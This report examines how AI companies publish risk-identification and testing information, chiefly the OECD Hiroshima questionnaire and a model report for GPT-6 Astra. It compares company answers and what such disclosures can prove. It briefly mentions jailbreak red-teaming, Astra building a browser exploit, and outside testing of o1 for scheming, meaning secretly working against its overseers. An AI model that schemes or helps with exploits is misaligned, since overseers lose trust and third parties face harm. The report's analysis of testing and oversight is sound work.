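# Public Reports by AI Companies on Risk Identification and Testing: What They Can and Cannot Show

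## What do AI companies publish about risk and testing, and how is publication meant to work?

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish a good deal about which harms they considered, how they tested for them, what the tests found and why they judged a product fit to release. This reporting began as a voluntary practice. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a Code of Conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, including public reporting. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, turned the Code into a questionnaire in February 2025 and posts the companies' answers online. It launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 (OECD, 2026). European law now requires some reporting as well. But the companies still write nearly all of this material themselves, about tests that readers did not observe, and it is unclear how much an outsider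 can learn from it.

### One model from training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, makes a convenient example because the company published something at several stages along the way.

The work starts with risk identification, in which staff write down who might do severe harm with the model, how they might do it, and which steps the model would help with. OpenAI's model report for Astra, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), lists three cyber catastrophes that the company planned against: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that causes billions in losses. The company also considered the risk that the model would take a harmful action that nobody asked for.

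Next come capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, written for SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Astra got 55.78% right. The yardstick was 31%, OpenAI's estimate of how an expert at the 80th percentile would score. (A model may also refuse a question it could have answered, so OpenAI worked out a second figure that counts refusals as successes: 63.11%.)

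Companies partly decide in advance how to act on such scores. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open new routes. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only the goal.

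OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition, and that it was pausing any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the definition (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI's experts had set the model to attack a web browser. After 29 hours Astra had combined previously unknown flaws into a working exploit against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the exploit to the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, those on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose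 the more cautious reading, which shows that even a strictly worded threshold leaves room for judgement about which evidence counts.

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system misbehave, often with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's training to refuse. Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards through a testing interface that showed them which part of the system had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and added protections against them.

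At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders, then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the decision. For Astra, they had an internal Safeguards Report, and a summary of it is public. A company can also decide to limit access. OpenAI first opened Astra's most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers. Anthropic, a rival developer, released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted customers.

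### Five kinds of document

Public information about how AI companies identify and test for risks comes in five kinds of document, which differ considerably in who is responsible for them.

| Document | Who writes it | What it is about | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The company, answering the OECD's questions | The company's practices in general | OECD staff, for completeness and working links only |
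| Safety framework | The company | What it will do if a model becomes dangerous enough | No outsider, unless the company or a law arranges it |
| Model report | The company, often with results from outside testers | One model or a family of models | Nobody as a whole; outside testers can vouch for their own results |
| Filing required by law | The company | Whatever the law lists | Depends on the law |
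| Index | Researchers or campaigners | How much several companies disclose | The compilers, who look for disclosure and not for safety |

The OECD asks each company that fills in the Hiroshima questionnaire to attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD states in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it will not check the substance of the answers and that a listing on its site is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

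Safety frameworks and model reports are best read together, because each is hard to judge alone. The framework states what the company promises to do, and readers can check the model report to see whether the company did it.

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how much a law can require companies to disclose. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires the largest ones to report twice a year on specified matters, publish audit reports, and share data with outside researchers. With an index, outsiders choose the questions and score what they find. The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index marked ten major AI developers against 100 indicators, and the average score was 37. The index measures openness, so a company could score well by fully describing a model that nobody should release.

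### From disclosure to changed conduct

Publishing a test result does not by itself make anyone safer. The best-known account of how publication might help comes from Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007), which examines American disclosure policies on subjects from company finances to restaurant hygiene. The book describes an "action cycle" in which a discloser publishes information, users receive it, understand it and make a different decision because of it, and the discloser notices and changes what it does.

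Los Angeles County's restaurant grades, introduced in 1997, show how publishing information can improve safety. Restaurants display a letter grade from health inspectors at the entrance, diners avoid those with a C, and the lost revenue leads kitchens to become cleaner. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell significantly. But people can also respond to information in ways that don't help them. Shoppers who read a nutrition label and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat don't improve their heart health.

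On this account, whether users take up information depends on whether it helps them get something they want, whether it reaches them at the time and in the form in which they make the decision, and whether they can understand it. AI reports have trouble with all three. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey of people who work on AI, the group most likely to have read the answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire. About half of the 110 respondents had some familiarity with the questionnaire but no detailed knowledge of it. Astra's system card covers dozens of evaluations, and OpenAI warns in it that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. OpenAI's seven-point summary, *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, is much easier to read, but it compares Astra with OpenAI's own previous model, which is little use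 to a buyer choosing between Astra and a competitor's product.

Disclosing complicated information can still be effective if somebody translates it. American banks have to disclose their mortgage lending by race and income. Hardly any borrowers look at the figures, but community groups used them to press the banks for fairer lending. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a later chapter of *Full Disclosure*, describes how a toxicologist and two computer specialists built Scorecard, a website that turned raw tonnages of factory pollution into local maps and rankings. For AI, the compilers of indexes are the obvious candidates to do this translation. But *Full Disclosure* notes that simple ratings tend to confuse people when the underlying knowledge is changing fast or when users want different things from it, and both are true of AI testing.

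The possible users of these reports want different things. A business customer has to decide whether the version on offer is safe for its own purpose, so it wants to know the known limitations and test results, how the supplier handles incidents, and whether an auditor has looked at any of this. Investors care about what could cost money, such as liability, a security breach or a late launch. OpenAI, for example, held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. A regulator needs enough dated evidence about a particular model to tell whether the company kept to the law or to its own commitments. Competitors want to know which tests a rival runs and where it sets its thresholds, and they want some assurance that the rival isn't cutting corners to get ahead of them. Researchers need the most detail, because they can't repeat a test or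 find its flaws without the questions, the scoring rules and the exact model version.

The last step in the cycle is the company's response. Fung, Graham and Weil argue that disclosers respond when users' reactions affect something they care about, such as profit, market share or reputation. The owner of a polluting factory, for example, has little reason to care if the neighbours move away. By the same reasoning, an AI company will respond to a lost contract or a regulator's order, but will respond to a researcher's critical paper mainly if customers, journalists or officials pick it up. Managers sometimes act before anyone has reacted, because they anticipate the reaction. That may already be happening with AI reports, though it would be hard to see from outside.

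This theory's account of the users' side of the cycle assumes that the disclosed information is accurate, which outsiders have trouble establishing for AI reports. The policies studied are also mostly legal mandates. According to the same research, companies that disclose voluntarily have many incentives to tell less than the whole story.

### Four claims in one sentence

A reader could take the sentence "we red-team our models before release" as support for any of four claims, which require very different evidence: that a red-teaming procedure exists, that the company followed it for a given model, that the procedure was capable of finding the risk, or that the remaining risk is acceptable.

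To show that the procedure exists, a company needs only a written policy, staff with a budget, and perhaps a contract with a testing firm. Even so, it can be hard to tell whether a procedure exists yet. Bogen and colleagues found that most companies answering the questionnaire did not clearly separate practices already in use from those they were planning or trying out.

To show that it followed the procedure for one model, a company needs records of the dates, the testers' names, what they tried, which version they attacked, and which safeguards were on. The version matters because developers keep adjusting a model until launch, and often afterwards. SecureBio, for example, tested pre-release checkpoints (saved states) of Astra. Ideally, the testers would confirm the records themselves. OpenAI's account of the jailbreak testing gives the number of private firms but not their names, so outsiders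 don't know whom to ask for confirmation.

Whether the procedure could have found the risk is harder to judge. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem that was there. Evidence for this includes the testers' skill, hours and access, and the range of harms they looked for. A trial run in which someone plants known weaknesses and counts how many the testers catch would be better evidence. For Astra, OpenAI provides some evidence about access, since the four firms saw more of the system's inner workings than an ordinary customer does. But OpenAI's own red-teamers, who could also read the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits. The two results may not conflict, because the outside firms may have started after the fixes, or the jailbreaks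 OpenAI found may have fallen below OpenAI's severity threshold. How reassuring it is that the four firms found nothing depends on which explanation is correct.

The claim that the remaining risk is acceptable is of a different kind. It requires an estimate of what could still go wrong with the safeguards in place, how likely that is and how bad it would be, as well as a standard for how much risk is too much. The standard is a value judgement, so no test can supply it. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its leadership decides when they do. The public summary shows that the leadership reached this judgement and gives some of its reasons.

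None of these claims implies the next. A company can have a procedure but skip it under deadline pressure. It can follow the procedure but use tests too weak to find anything. It can also run excellent tests, find a serious risk and release the model anyway.

Companies' claims also differ in who has confirmed them. A documented process is a procedure that a company says it has, whether or not anyone has confirmed that its staff follow it. Verified substance is what someone outside the company has confirmed about what it did and found, and it is a mistake to read a documented process as if it had been verified. Irregular's count of 86 solved challenges comes close to verified substance, although readers have it through OpenAI's summary. Documentation is still useful without verification. Bogen and colleagues point out that internal records can help a company notice risks, and they treat public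 disclosure as a separate activity, typically with less detail.

Readers have reason to be cautious about claims that careless companies can make as easily as serious ones. Suppose an outsider believes that half of all AI companies red-team seriously. If every company would write "we red-team our models", because it takes no effort to write and nobody can check it, then reading the sentence leaves the outsider's estimate at one half. Now suppose that a check is likely enough that only one in five careless companies would write it, while all the serious ones still would. The chance that a company making the claim is serious then rises to five in six. Economists call effortless, unchecked statements cheap talk. Cheap talk can inform when speaker and listener want the same outcome, but a company with a product to sell can't count on readers to assume that.

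In practice, publishing inaccurate information usually carries some risk for a company. The OECD can delist a company that turns out to have given information it did not believe to be accurate. Publishing specific figures adds to the risk, because they can turn out to be wrong. Within three weeks of Astra's launch, OpenAI had corrected the model's published scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, after discovering it had misconfigured the test.

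## What does the Hiroshima questionnaire ask, and who checks the answers?

The Hiroshima questionnaire is named after the city where the G7's leaders met in May 2023 and started a joint process on generative AI. That December, their digital ministers adopted a package of policies that included the Code of Conduct. The Code came without a way to monitor it. In March 2024, the ministers committed to providing one, and the G7 asked the OECD to work out how.

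The OECD tested a draft questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the group included large developers, start-ups, research institutes, and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing. The final version came out on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had committed to answering it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. In its announcement, the OECD (2025) promised that companies would for the first time be able to provide "comparable information" on how they manage AI risks, which is a demanding aim because most of the questions are open.

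### The questions in version 1

The first form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven parts:

1. risk identification and evaluation (eight questions)
2. risk management and information security (eight)
3. transparency reporting on advanced AI systems (five)
4. organisational governance, incident management and transparency (eight)
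5. content authentication and provenance, meaning ways to tell people that a machine made something (two)
6. research and investment on safety and societal risks (four)
7. advancing human and global interests, such as digital literacy (four)

About a fifth of the questions deal with how a company finds and evaluates risks. The OECD set no page limit, and each company decides whether to write about particular models or about its practices in general.

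Question 1a asks how the company defines or classifies types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". The form doesn't define "unreasonable". A company can answer with a list of categories, such as misuse, bias and accidents, without mentioning any risk it found in its own products.

In 1b, the company describes the practices it uses to identify and evaluate vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse "throughout the AI lifecycle". That covers everything from choosing training data to monitoring customers, so each company has to pick what to write about.

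Question 1c asks how the company tests, for example by red-teaming, whether a model or system is fit to move beyond the development stage. The company doesn't have to report what the tests found, what result would have stopped the release, or who could have stopped it. "Our safety team red-teams every major model and reports its findings to senior management" would be a complete answer. Even a much longer answer would mainly be evidence that a testing procedure exists.

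In question 1d, the OECD asks companies whether they use incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to help identify risks. They can answer with one word, "Yes" or "No". Anthropic answered "Yes" in 2025.

Question 1e combines three questions. Does the company use quantitative or qualitative metrics to evaluate risk, and with what caveats? Can a diverse set of people report vulnerabilities and incidents to it? Does it run incentive programmes for people who disclose problems responsibly? A company has to give the caveats that go with its metrics but not the metrics' values. Answering any one of the three questions is enough to fill the answer box, which matters because the OECD's staff check only for completeness.

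Item 1f also covers whether and how the company uses independent outside experts, and whether third parties can report risks to it, which partly repeats 1e. The company doesn't have to name the experts, describe their access to the model, or share their conclusions.

Question 1g covers international technical standards and best practices for evaluating risk. The wording is "contribute to the development of and/or use", so a company that helps develop a standard but does not use it can truthfully answer yes. Finally, question 1h covers how the company works with others across sectors to assess and adopt measures against risks, "in particular systemic risks", another term the form does not define.

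A company could answer all eight questions fully and honestly without naming a specific risk, a capability threshold, a test result, a date or a failure. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions' wording for the vague answers in the first year. Many questions take the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies tended to reply that they do X without saying much about what it involves. Bogen and colleagues also point out that the OECD designed the form to document and compare approaches, not to evaluate how well they work.

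Later questions come closer to the substance of testing. In 2b the OECD asks how testing informs a company's actions against the risks it has identified. The most useful answer would describe a test that went badly and what the company changed as a result, but the OECD doesn't ask for an example. In 2c it asks when, "if at all", testing takes place in secure environments, and how.

In question 3a, companies state whether they publish reports on what their systems can do and where they fail, how often they update these reports, and which items from a list they include. The list includes the "details and results" of safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming. For these results, the OECD asks only whether the company publishes them elsewhere, so a reader who wants them has to find the company's model reports.

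### What the OECD checks

The OECD's staff confirm that the organisation making a submission comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that links and other supporting materials open. Eligible countries are members of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, and those that have signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The staff do not assess the substance of the answers. This rule dates from the framework's launch, and *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), a law-firm note from Inside Global Tech published that month, describes it.

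These checks are easy to pass. Several organisations in the first round answered "not applicable" to multiple questions, so that apparently counts as an answer. A working link can lead to a page that doesn't answer the question, and a company can rewrite the page soon after the check.

The company is responsible for the accuracy of its answers. At the end of Version 1, it ticks a box to confirm that its information is "accurate and truthful at the time of submission to the best of your knowledge". The confirmation therefore covers only what the company knew when it submitted the form. A company that never ran the test that would have revealed a problem can tick the box in good faith. The Word version of the form has no line for the name of an executive who vouches for the answers.

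Under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Brand, the OECD lists the names and logos of companies that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire. The listing isn't an endorsement, but the OECD can withdraw it if an organisation is from an ineligible country, hasn't reported for over a year, ignores a request for further information, knowingly gives inaccurate information, or acts in a way "not in line with its submission".

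That last ground is potentially strong because it covers what a company does as well as what it writes. A company that reported red-teaming every model and then skipped one could lose its place. But the rules don't specify who would discover this. Staff don't assess the substance of reports, so it would probably take a whistleblower, a journalist or a court case. The OECD may also request supporting information that isn't public, which would allow a real check, but the rules don't require it to do so or to publish what it learns.

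The checks on version 2.0 are a little less clear. In June 2026 the OECD still described the same three checks on its site for the 2.0 pilot, along with the duty to attest to accuracy. On the page that carries the finished reports, however, the OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before it publishes them. The two statements are compatible if "review" refers to the content and not to gaps and dead links, though a reader could fairly take the second to mean that nobody looks at the submissions at all. The Word version of the 2.0 form lacks the old accuracy tick-box, but the online form may still have one.

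### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD revised the questionnaire to attract more organisations, especially small and medium-sized firms, and to cover AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some independence, often by using other software. It tested the revision with organisations from seven countries. According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft says it took part in the informal, OECD-led task force that developed the new version. So at least one company that answers the questions also helped to shape them. That is hard to avoid in a voluntary scheme, but it is a good reason to check which questions became easier as well as which became sharper.

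The new form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions, but many have sub-questions, so the form has been shortened less than that number suggests. An organisation first states whether it develops models, builds applications on them, or deploys them (it can tick more than one). Symbols beside each question show which roles it is meant for. Most questions are for all three roles, and only the one on sources of training data is for model developers alone.

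| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | 1a: open question | 1: tick-boxes, including one for safeguards tied to capability thresholds |
| Thresholds | No question | 1A: free text on when a severe risk counts as "unreasonable" |
| Ways of finding risks | 1b: open question | 2: 17 named practices to tick, with separate boxes for internal and independent red-teaming |
| Testing and release | 1c: how the company tests fitness for release | 2.A: who decides on release, on what evidence, and with what sign-offs and safeguards |
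| Incident reports | 1d: yes or no | 2.B: how they lead to corrective action |
| Reports from outsiders, and rewards for them | Parts of 1e and 1f | 3 and 4: tick-boxes, with web links or details |
| Secure testing | 2c: when, "if at all", and how | 8: 15 named measures to tick |
| Published results | 3a: "details and results" of evaluations | 15.A: "summary of results", with links |
| AI agents | No question | 14: whether the company builds or uses them, and which kinds of control it applies |

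Question 2.A, on the release decision, is probably the most valuable addition. A company that answers it properly has to say who can authorize a model's release and what that person needs to see first, and a reader can later compare this with what the company did. Question 1A asks about thresholds for the first time, although a company without formal thresholds can describe its policies or decision process instead. Question 2 also asks, yes or no, whether any national AI safety or security institute takes part in the company's testing. An outsider has some chance of checking that answer by asking the institute.

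The question on agents includes a box labeled "Not currently implemented". Few other parts of the form make it so easy for a company to admit a gap. Bogen and colleagues had urged the OECD to have companies separate what they do from what they plan to do, but version 2.0 does little to separate the two outside the agent question and an optional remark about how users learn that they are dealing with an AI system.

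The new form requires less in some places. Version 1 listed "details and results" of evaluations among the things a company might publish, while version 2.0 lists only a "summary of results". A company may tick the box if it publishes a summary for "any" of its products, so one well-documented model is enough. Question 2b in version 1, about how testing informs action, has no direct successor. Question 15 repeats a fault of version 1 by asking both whether the company publishes reports and whether lay readers can understand them, but allowing only one answer of yes, no or not applicable.

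The largest loss in version 2.0 is that companies no longer have to describe how they test, as they did under version 1. A company can now tick "Internal red teaming" without explaining how its red team works. The closest it comes to explaining this is in a line of a table about the tools, metrics and practices it uses to "verify and validate" a system. Many questions have a "Metrics used" field, but it is for the names of metrics, not scores. Neither version requires companies to report any test results, dates or failures.

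In exchange, the OECD can count the answers. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that readers can now see how many organisations report a practice and, where there is free text, how they carry it out. For instance, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* states that of the first 31 organisations to submit reports, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. Nobody could have reliably extracted such figures from essays of varying length. But the figures are counts of what organisations claim. An organisation ticks the same box for internal red-teaming whether its team spent two days or six months on a model, and ticking it takes even less effort than writing a sentence.

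Bogen and colleagues also recommended in January 2026 that companies state whether anyone had independently audited parts of their report, who did so, when, and what they found. This would have let readers separate confirmed answers from unconfirmed ones without extra checking by the OECD. Version 2.0 has no such question. It mentions auditors only among the many groups with whom a company might share reports or collaborate, and it mentions independent testing and assurance only as examples of evidence that might inform a release. On its pilot site, the OECD estimates that the questionnaire takes about three to four hours to complete, which suggests that it expects companies to do little new investigation.

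### Who has reported

The OECD published the first batch of reports, from 19 organisations, in spring 2025. *A milestone in international AI transparency* names them all, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, several large Japanese technology firms, some small consultancies, and a preparatory school in Korea. Six more organisations, including Amazon, had submitted reports by the end of the year, bringing the total to 25. The OECD's analysis of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers only 20 organisations. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the first version of the scheme had submitted a report by the time Bogen and colleagues wrote. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French trade publication Alliancy, called the first-year total modest for an initiative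 backed by the G7.

When the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, about half of them from organisations that had not reported before, and published them all on 2 October. Four more appeared in November. By the end of that month, only about 20 of the organisations on the OECD's pledge list had reported, and nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again. All nine had gone more than a year without a new report, long enough for the OECD to delist them. The OECD has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027, so the totals may still grow.

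Among developers of large general-purpose models, the pledges turned out to be a poor guide to who would report:

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | On the May 2026 pledge list | Reported under 2.0 by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Not named | Probably |
| Cohere (Canada) | No | Yes | Yes |
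| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral (France) | No | Yes | No |

Google probably reported again in October 2026, though this is not certain. The text of the OECD's list of reports has one American entry from that month with no name. The 2025 entries have the same gap, and there the missing name can only be Google's, because every other organisation in the first batch is accounted for. Google's absence from the pledge list may be a similar fault, since the alphabetical columns are one name short at about the point where "Google" would appear.

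Two other large American developers, Meta and xAI, are not named in either year, and no Chinese company has reported. That leaves four or five current reports for comparing the leading developers.

The list also dates the companies' reports only by quarter. It places Anthropic's in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI's in the third. In that same quarter, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold, so the list doesn't show whether OpenAI completed the questionnaire before or after the finding.

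## What did companies answer, and can a reader compare them?

Two reports are comparable when the differences between them come from the companies themselves rather than from scope, definitions or method. The OECD has promised comparable reports since it launched the questionnaire. In its press release on version 2.0, the OECD (2026) stated that participating organisations "provide comparable information on their AI practices". A reader can test this by comparing several companies' answers to the same question.

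### Four answers about testing before release

Question 1c of version 1 asked how a company tests whether a model is fit to leave development. It is a good question to compare because it is close to what most outsiders want to know. The four companies compared here are OpenAI, Anthropic, the large Japanese technology firm Fujitsu, and Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees. All four reported again in 2026, but their answers to question 1c date from 2025 because the OECD dropped the question from version 2.0. The OECD publishes every company's answers under the same title, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*.

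OpenAI's *Transparency Report* (2025) has the fullest answer. OpenAI describes testing by people and by automated methods, using GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, as its example. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, tested successive versions of the model for several months before launch. OpenAI also names four outside bodies that have tested its models: the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, and two independent groups, METR and Apollo. Apollo tested another model, o1, for scheming (secretly working against the people in charge of it), and METR tested how well o1 could act on its own and do AI research. OpenAI links to its model reports for the testers' findings.

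Anthropic's *Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question with one sentence directing the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website.

Fujitsu's *Transparency Report* (2025) describes two tools that the company developed with Ben-Gurion University in Israel. One is a scanner that checks language models for more than 7,700 known vulnerabilities. The other is a "guardrail" that blocks attacks, so it is mainly a defence and only partly a test. Fujitsu doesn't name any model of its own that it has scanned.

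Data Privacy and AI's *Transparency Report* (2025) explains in its answer to question 1c that the firm is a consultancy and, for testing, refers to tools such as Orthrus, made by AI & Partners. Three questions later, the firm mentions that it belongs to AI & Partners' network of experts, so someone who reads only 1c would miss the connection.

| In the answer to 1c | OpenAI | Anthropic | Fujitsu | Data Privacy and AI |
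|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a model | GPT-4o and o1 | No | No, only its own tools | No, only another firm's tool |
| Gives a number | Over 100 testers, 45 languages, 29 countries | No | Over 7,700 vulnerabilities | No |
| Gives a date for the tests | No | No | No | No |
| Identifies the testers | Four organisations, but not the 100 individuals | No | No | No |
| States a result | No, links to model reports | No | No | No |
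| Says what decision followed | No | No | No | No |

The table accurately records the four companies' answers, but it would be a mistake to use it to rank their testing, because "No" means something different in each column. OpenAI appears the most open of the four and Anthropic is tied for the least, but Anthropic keeps the material elsewhere. Later in its submission, Anthropic states that its public documents include every item on the OECD's list, which covers red-teaming results, and it points to the model report for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model at the time. Data Privacy and AI has no model to test. Fujitsu sells mostly to companies and public bodies, and it reports that it gives customers details of a model's evaluation and weaknesses during contract talks, at whatever level the customer requires.

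The numbers don't make the answers much easier to compare either. OpenAI's 100 is the number of testers, and Fujitsu's 7,700 is the number of weaknesses a scanner looks for. A reader can't tell from these answers how many hours OpenAI's testers worked, or how many of the 7,700 weaknesses turned up in a Fujitsu model. OpenAI's example was about eleven months old when the company submitted it, and OpenAI doesn't say in its answer whether later models had as many testers.

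Question 2b asks how testing informs action, so it comes closer than 1c to asking what decision followed from a test. OpenAI answers that red-teaming findings "often lead to" fixes such as retraining or extra product safeguards, but gives no example. Fujitsu describes a risk assessment in which it recommends its own fairness tool to project teams. Anthropic links to the same section of its website as before.

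Some answers are also hard to compare because companies spread them across the form. Question 1f covers outside experts and how third parties can report risks. OpenAI answers "Yes" and refers back to 1c, where it discusses the experts. Most of its information on third-party reports is under 1e, so a reader comparing companies question by question would give OpenAI too little credit on 1f.

### Links in place of answers

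Anthropic refers to its Transparency Hub in 36 of its 39 answers, and many of those 36 contain nothing else. This is sensible because several schemes ask AI companies for similar information, and one public page is easier to keep up to date than many copies.

A reader can no longer tell from the submission what Anthropic was claiming when it filed, because the linked pages have changed. In 2026, Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the part of the hub that most of the answers link to, listed the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the company's outside evaluators. The US government gave its AI safety institute that name only in June 2025, about two months after Anthropic submitted its answers. Updating an institute's name is harmless, but a company could drop a commitment from a linked page just as easily, and the OECD's site would still show an answer dated 15 April 2025.

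The linked page also gives little detail. Anthropic writes there that it conducts "thorough testing" before releasing new models, which is about as specific as a typical answer to 1c. Readers have to go to the model reports for results.

### Plans and practices

Preferred Networks' *Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's red-teaming differently from one answer to another. Preferred Networks is a Japanese company that develops its own language model, PLaMo. Its whole answer to question 1c is "We are considering implementing red team testing for our LLM [large language model] products." In answer to 1f, it writes that an external organisation "will" do the red-teaming. In answer to 2e and 2h, it writes that red-teaming happens "as necessary".

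These statements could all be true. Preferred Networks may already red-team its other products, or a translator may have used the wrong tense. But a reader who saw only 2h would conclude that the company does red-teaming, and one who saw only 1c would conclude the opposite.

ABEJA, another Japanese AI developer, has a much firmer rule. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) states that every AI system must undergo predefined tests before release and that the company releases only those that pass. The report doesn't name the tests, the pass mark, or any system that failed.

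Preferred Networks' answer to 1c is probably better evidence than ABEJA's. A company has little reason to say publicly that it is still only considering a test unless that is true. A careless company could just as easily have written ABEJA's sentence, though nothing suggests that ABEJA is careless. Anyone who scored companies on the practices they claim would still rank ABEJA higher.

### What reviewers found across the submissions

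Bogen and colleagues looked for such patterns in all 24 submissions the OECD had received by late November 2025. They did the work for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. They also surveyed people in the AI field and interviewed some of the questionnaire's designers, campaigners, and staff at major developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems into use).

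The survey is the weakest part of the evidence. Bogen and colleagues recruited its 110 respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. The answers can show what kinds of complaint exist but not how common they are among business customers, for example. Bogen and colleagues also disclose a possible conflict of interest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all submitted reports to the OECD and give money to Brookings, and one of the review's ten authors has since taken a policy job at Amazon Web Services. It isn't obvious where this might have softened the review, since some of its sharpest criticism is of large developers.

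The findings about the submissions themselves are easier to check because the submissions are public. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with material on particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest combined the two or took another approach. A third of the submissions relied heavily on links, and about a third referred readers back to earlier answers, as OpenAI did in its answer to 1f.

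The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages, according to the list Bogen and colleagues compiled, but length is a poor guide to their substance. Data Privacy and AI wrote the shortest, at 9 pages, followed by Anthropic at 10. Microsoft wrote the longest. The second longest, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services firm that marked multiple sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. None of the nine Japanese submissions was longer than 18 pages, while five of the seven American ones were. That difference may have as much to do with language and corporate habit as with safety work.

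Bogen and colleagues found that organisations described their red-teaming and evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates or benchmark scores, that would let a reader judge whether the tests worked. Companies similarly wrote that they had privacy policies but gave little detail about what they did to keep personal information out of training data or a model's replies.

The review also found that reports tended to differ by type of company. Telecoms operators and IT services firms explained how AI fits into their existing committees and legal reviews but said little about the risks specific to advanced models. Smaller developers often gave detail about testing but little about governance, and some used the form partly to advertise. Some makers of large models described their policies at length but were vague about how these work in practice, and others mostly supplied links. Bogen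 and colleagues suggest that companies under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail in the form even though they have the staff to give more.

The OECD (2025) was more positive about nearly the same material. In a press release on its analysis of the first 20 submissions, it reported that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" for evaluating risks, and that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. Self-reports cannot easily support either finding. This was the first round of reporting, so the OECD had no earlier round to compare it with. A large firm with a policy department is also likely to describe its practices better than a small firm does, whether or not it carries them out better.

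The OECD's summary of the same analysis, *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, lists as the first of its ten main findings that organisations' approaches to identifying risks are as diverse as the risks that concern them. That may well be true, but if 20 organisations with the same approach had answered version 1, their reports would still have looked diverse, because each would have picked its own scope and level of detail. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, written for the regulatory news service MLex, attributed part of the wide variation between the reports to the form's lack of structure, though nobody has worked out how large that part is.

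According to Bogen and colleagues, researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the organisations that had reported, most of them Japanese and four American, and then held a consultation meeting. The organisations had various motives for taking part, and there was concern about the trade-off between a flexible form and a standard one. The researchers' proposal for a system to rank or score the reports met with objections.

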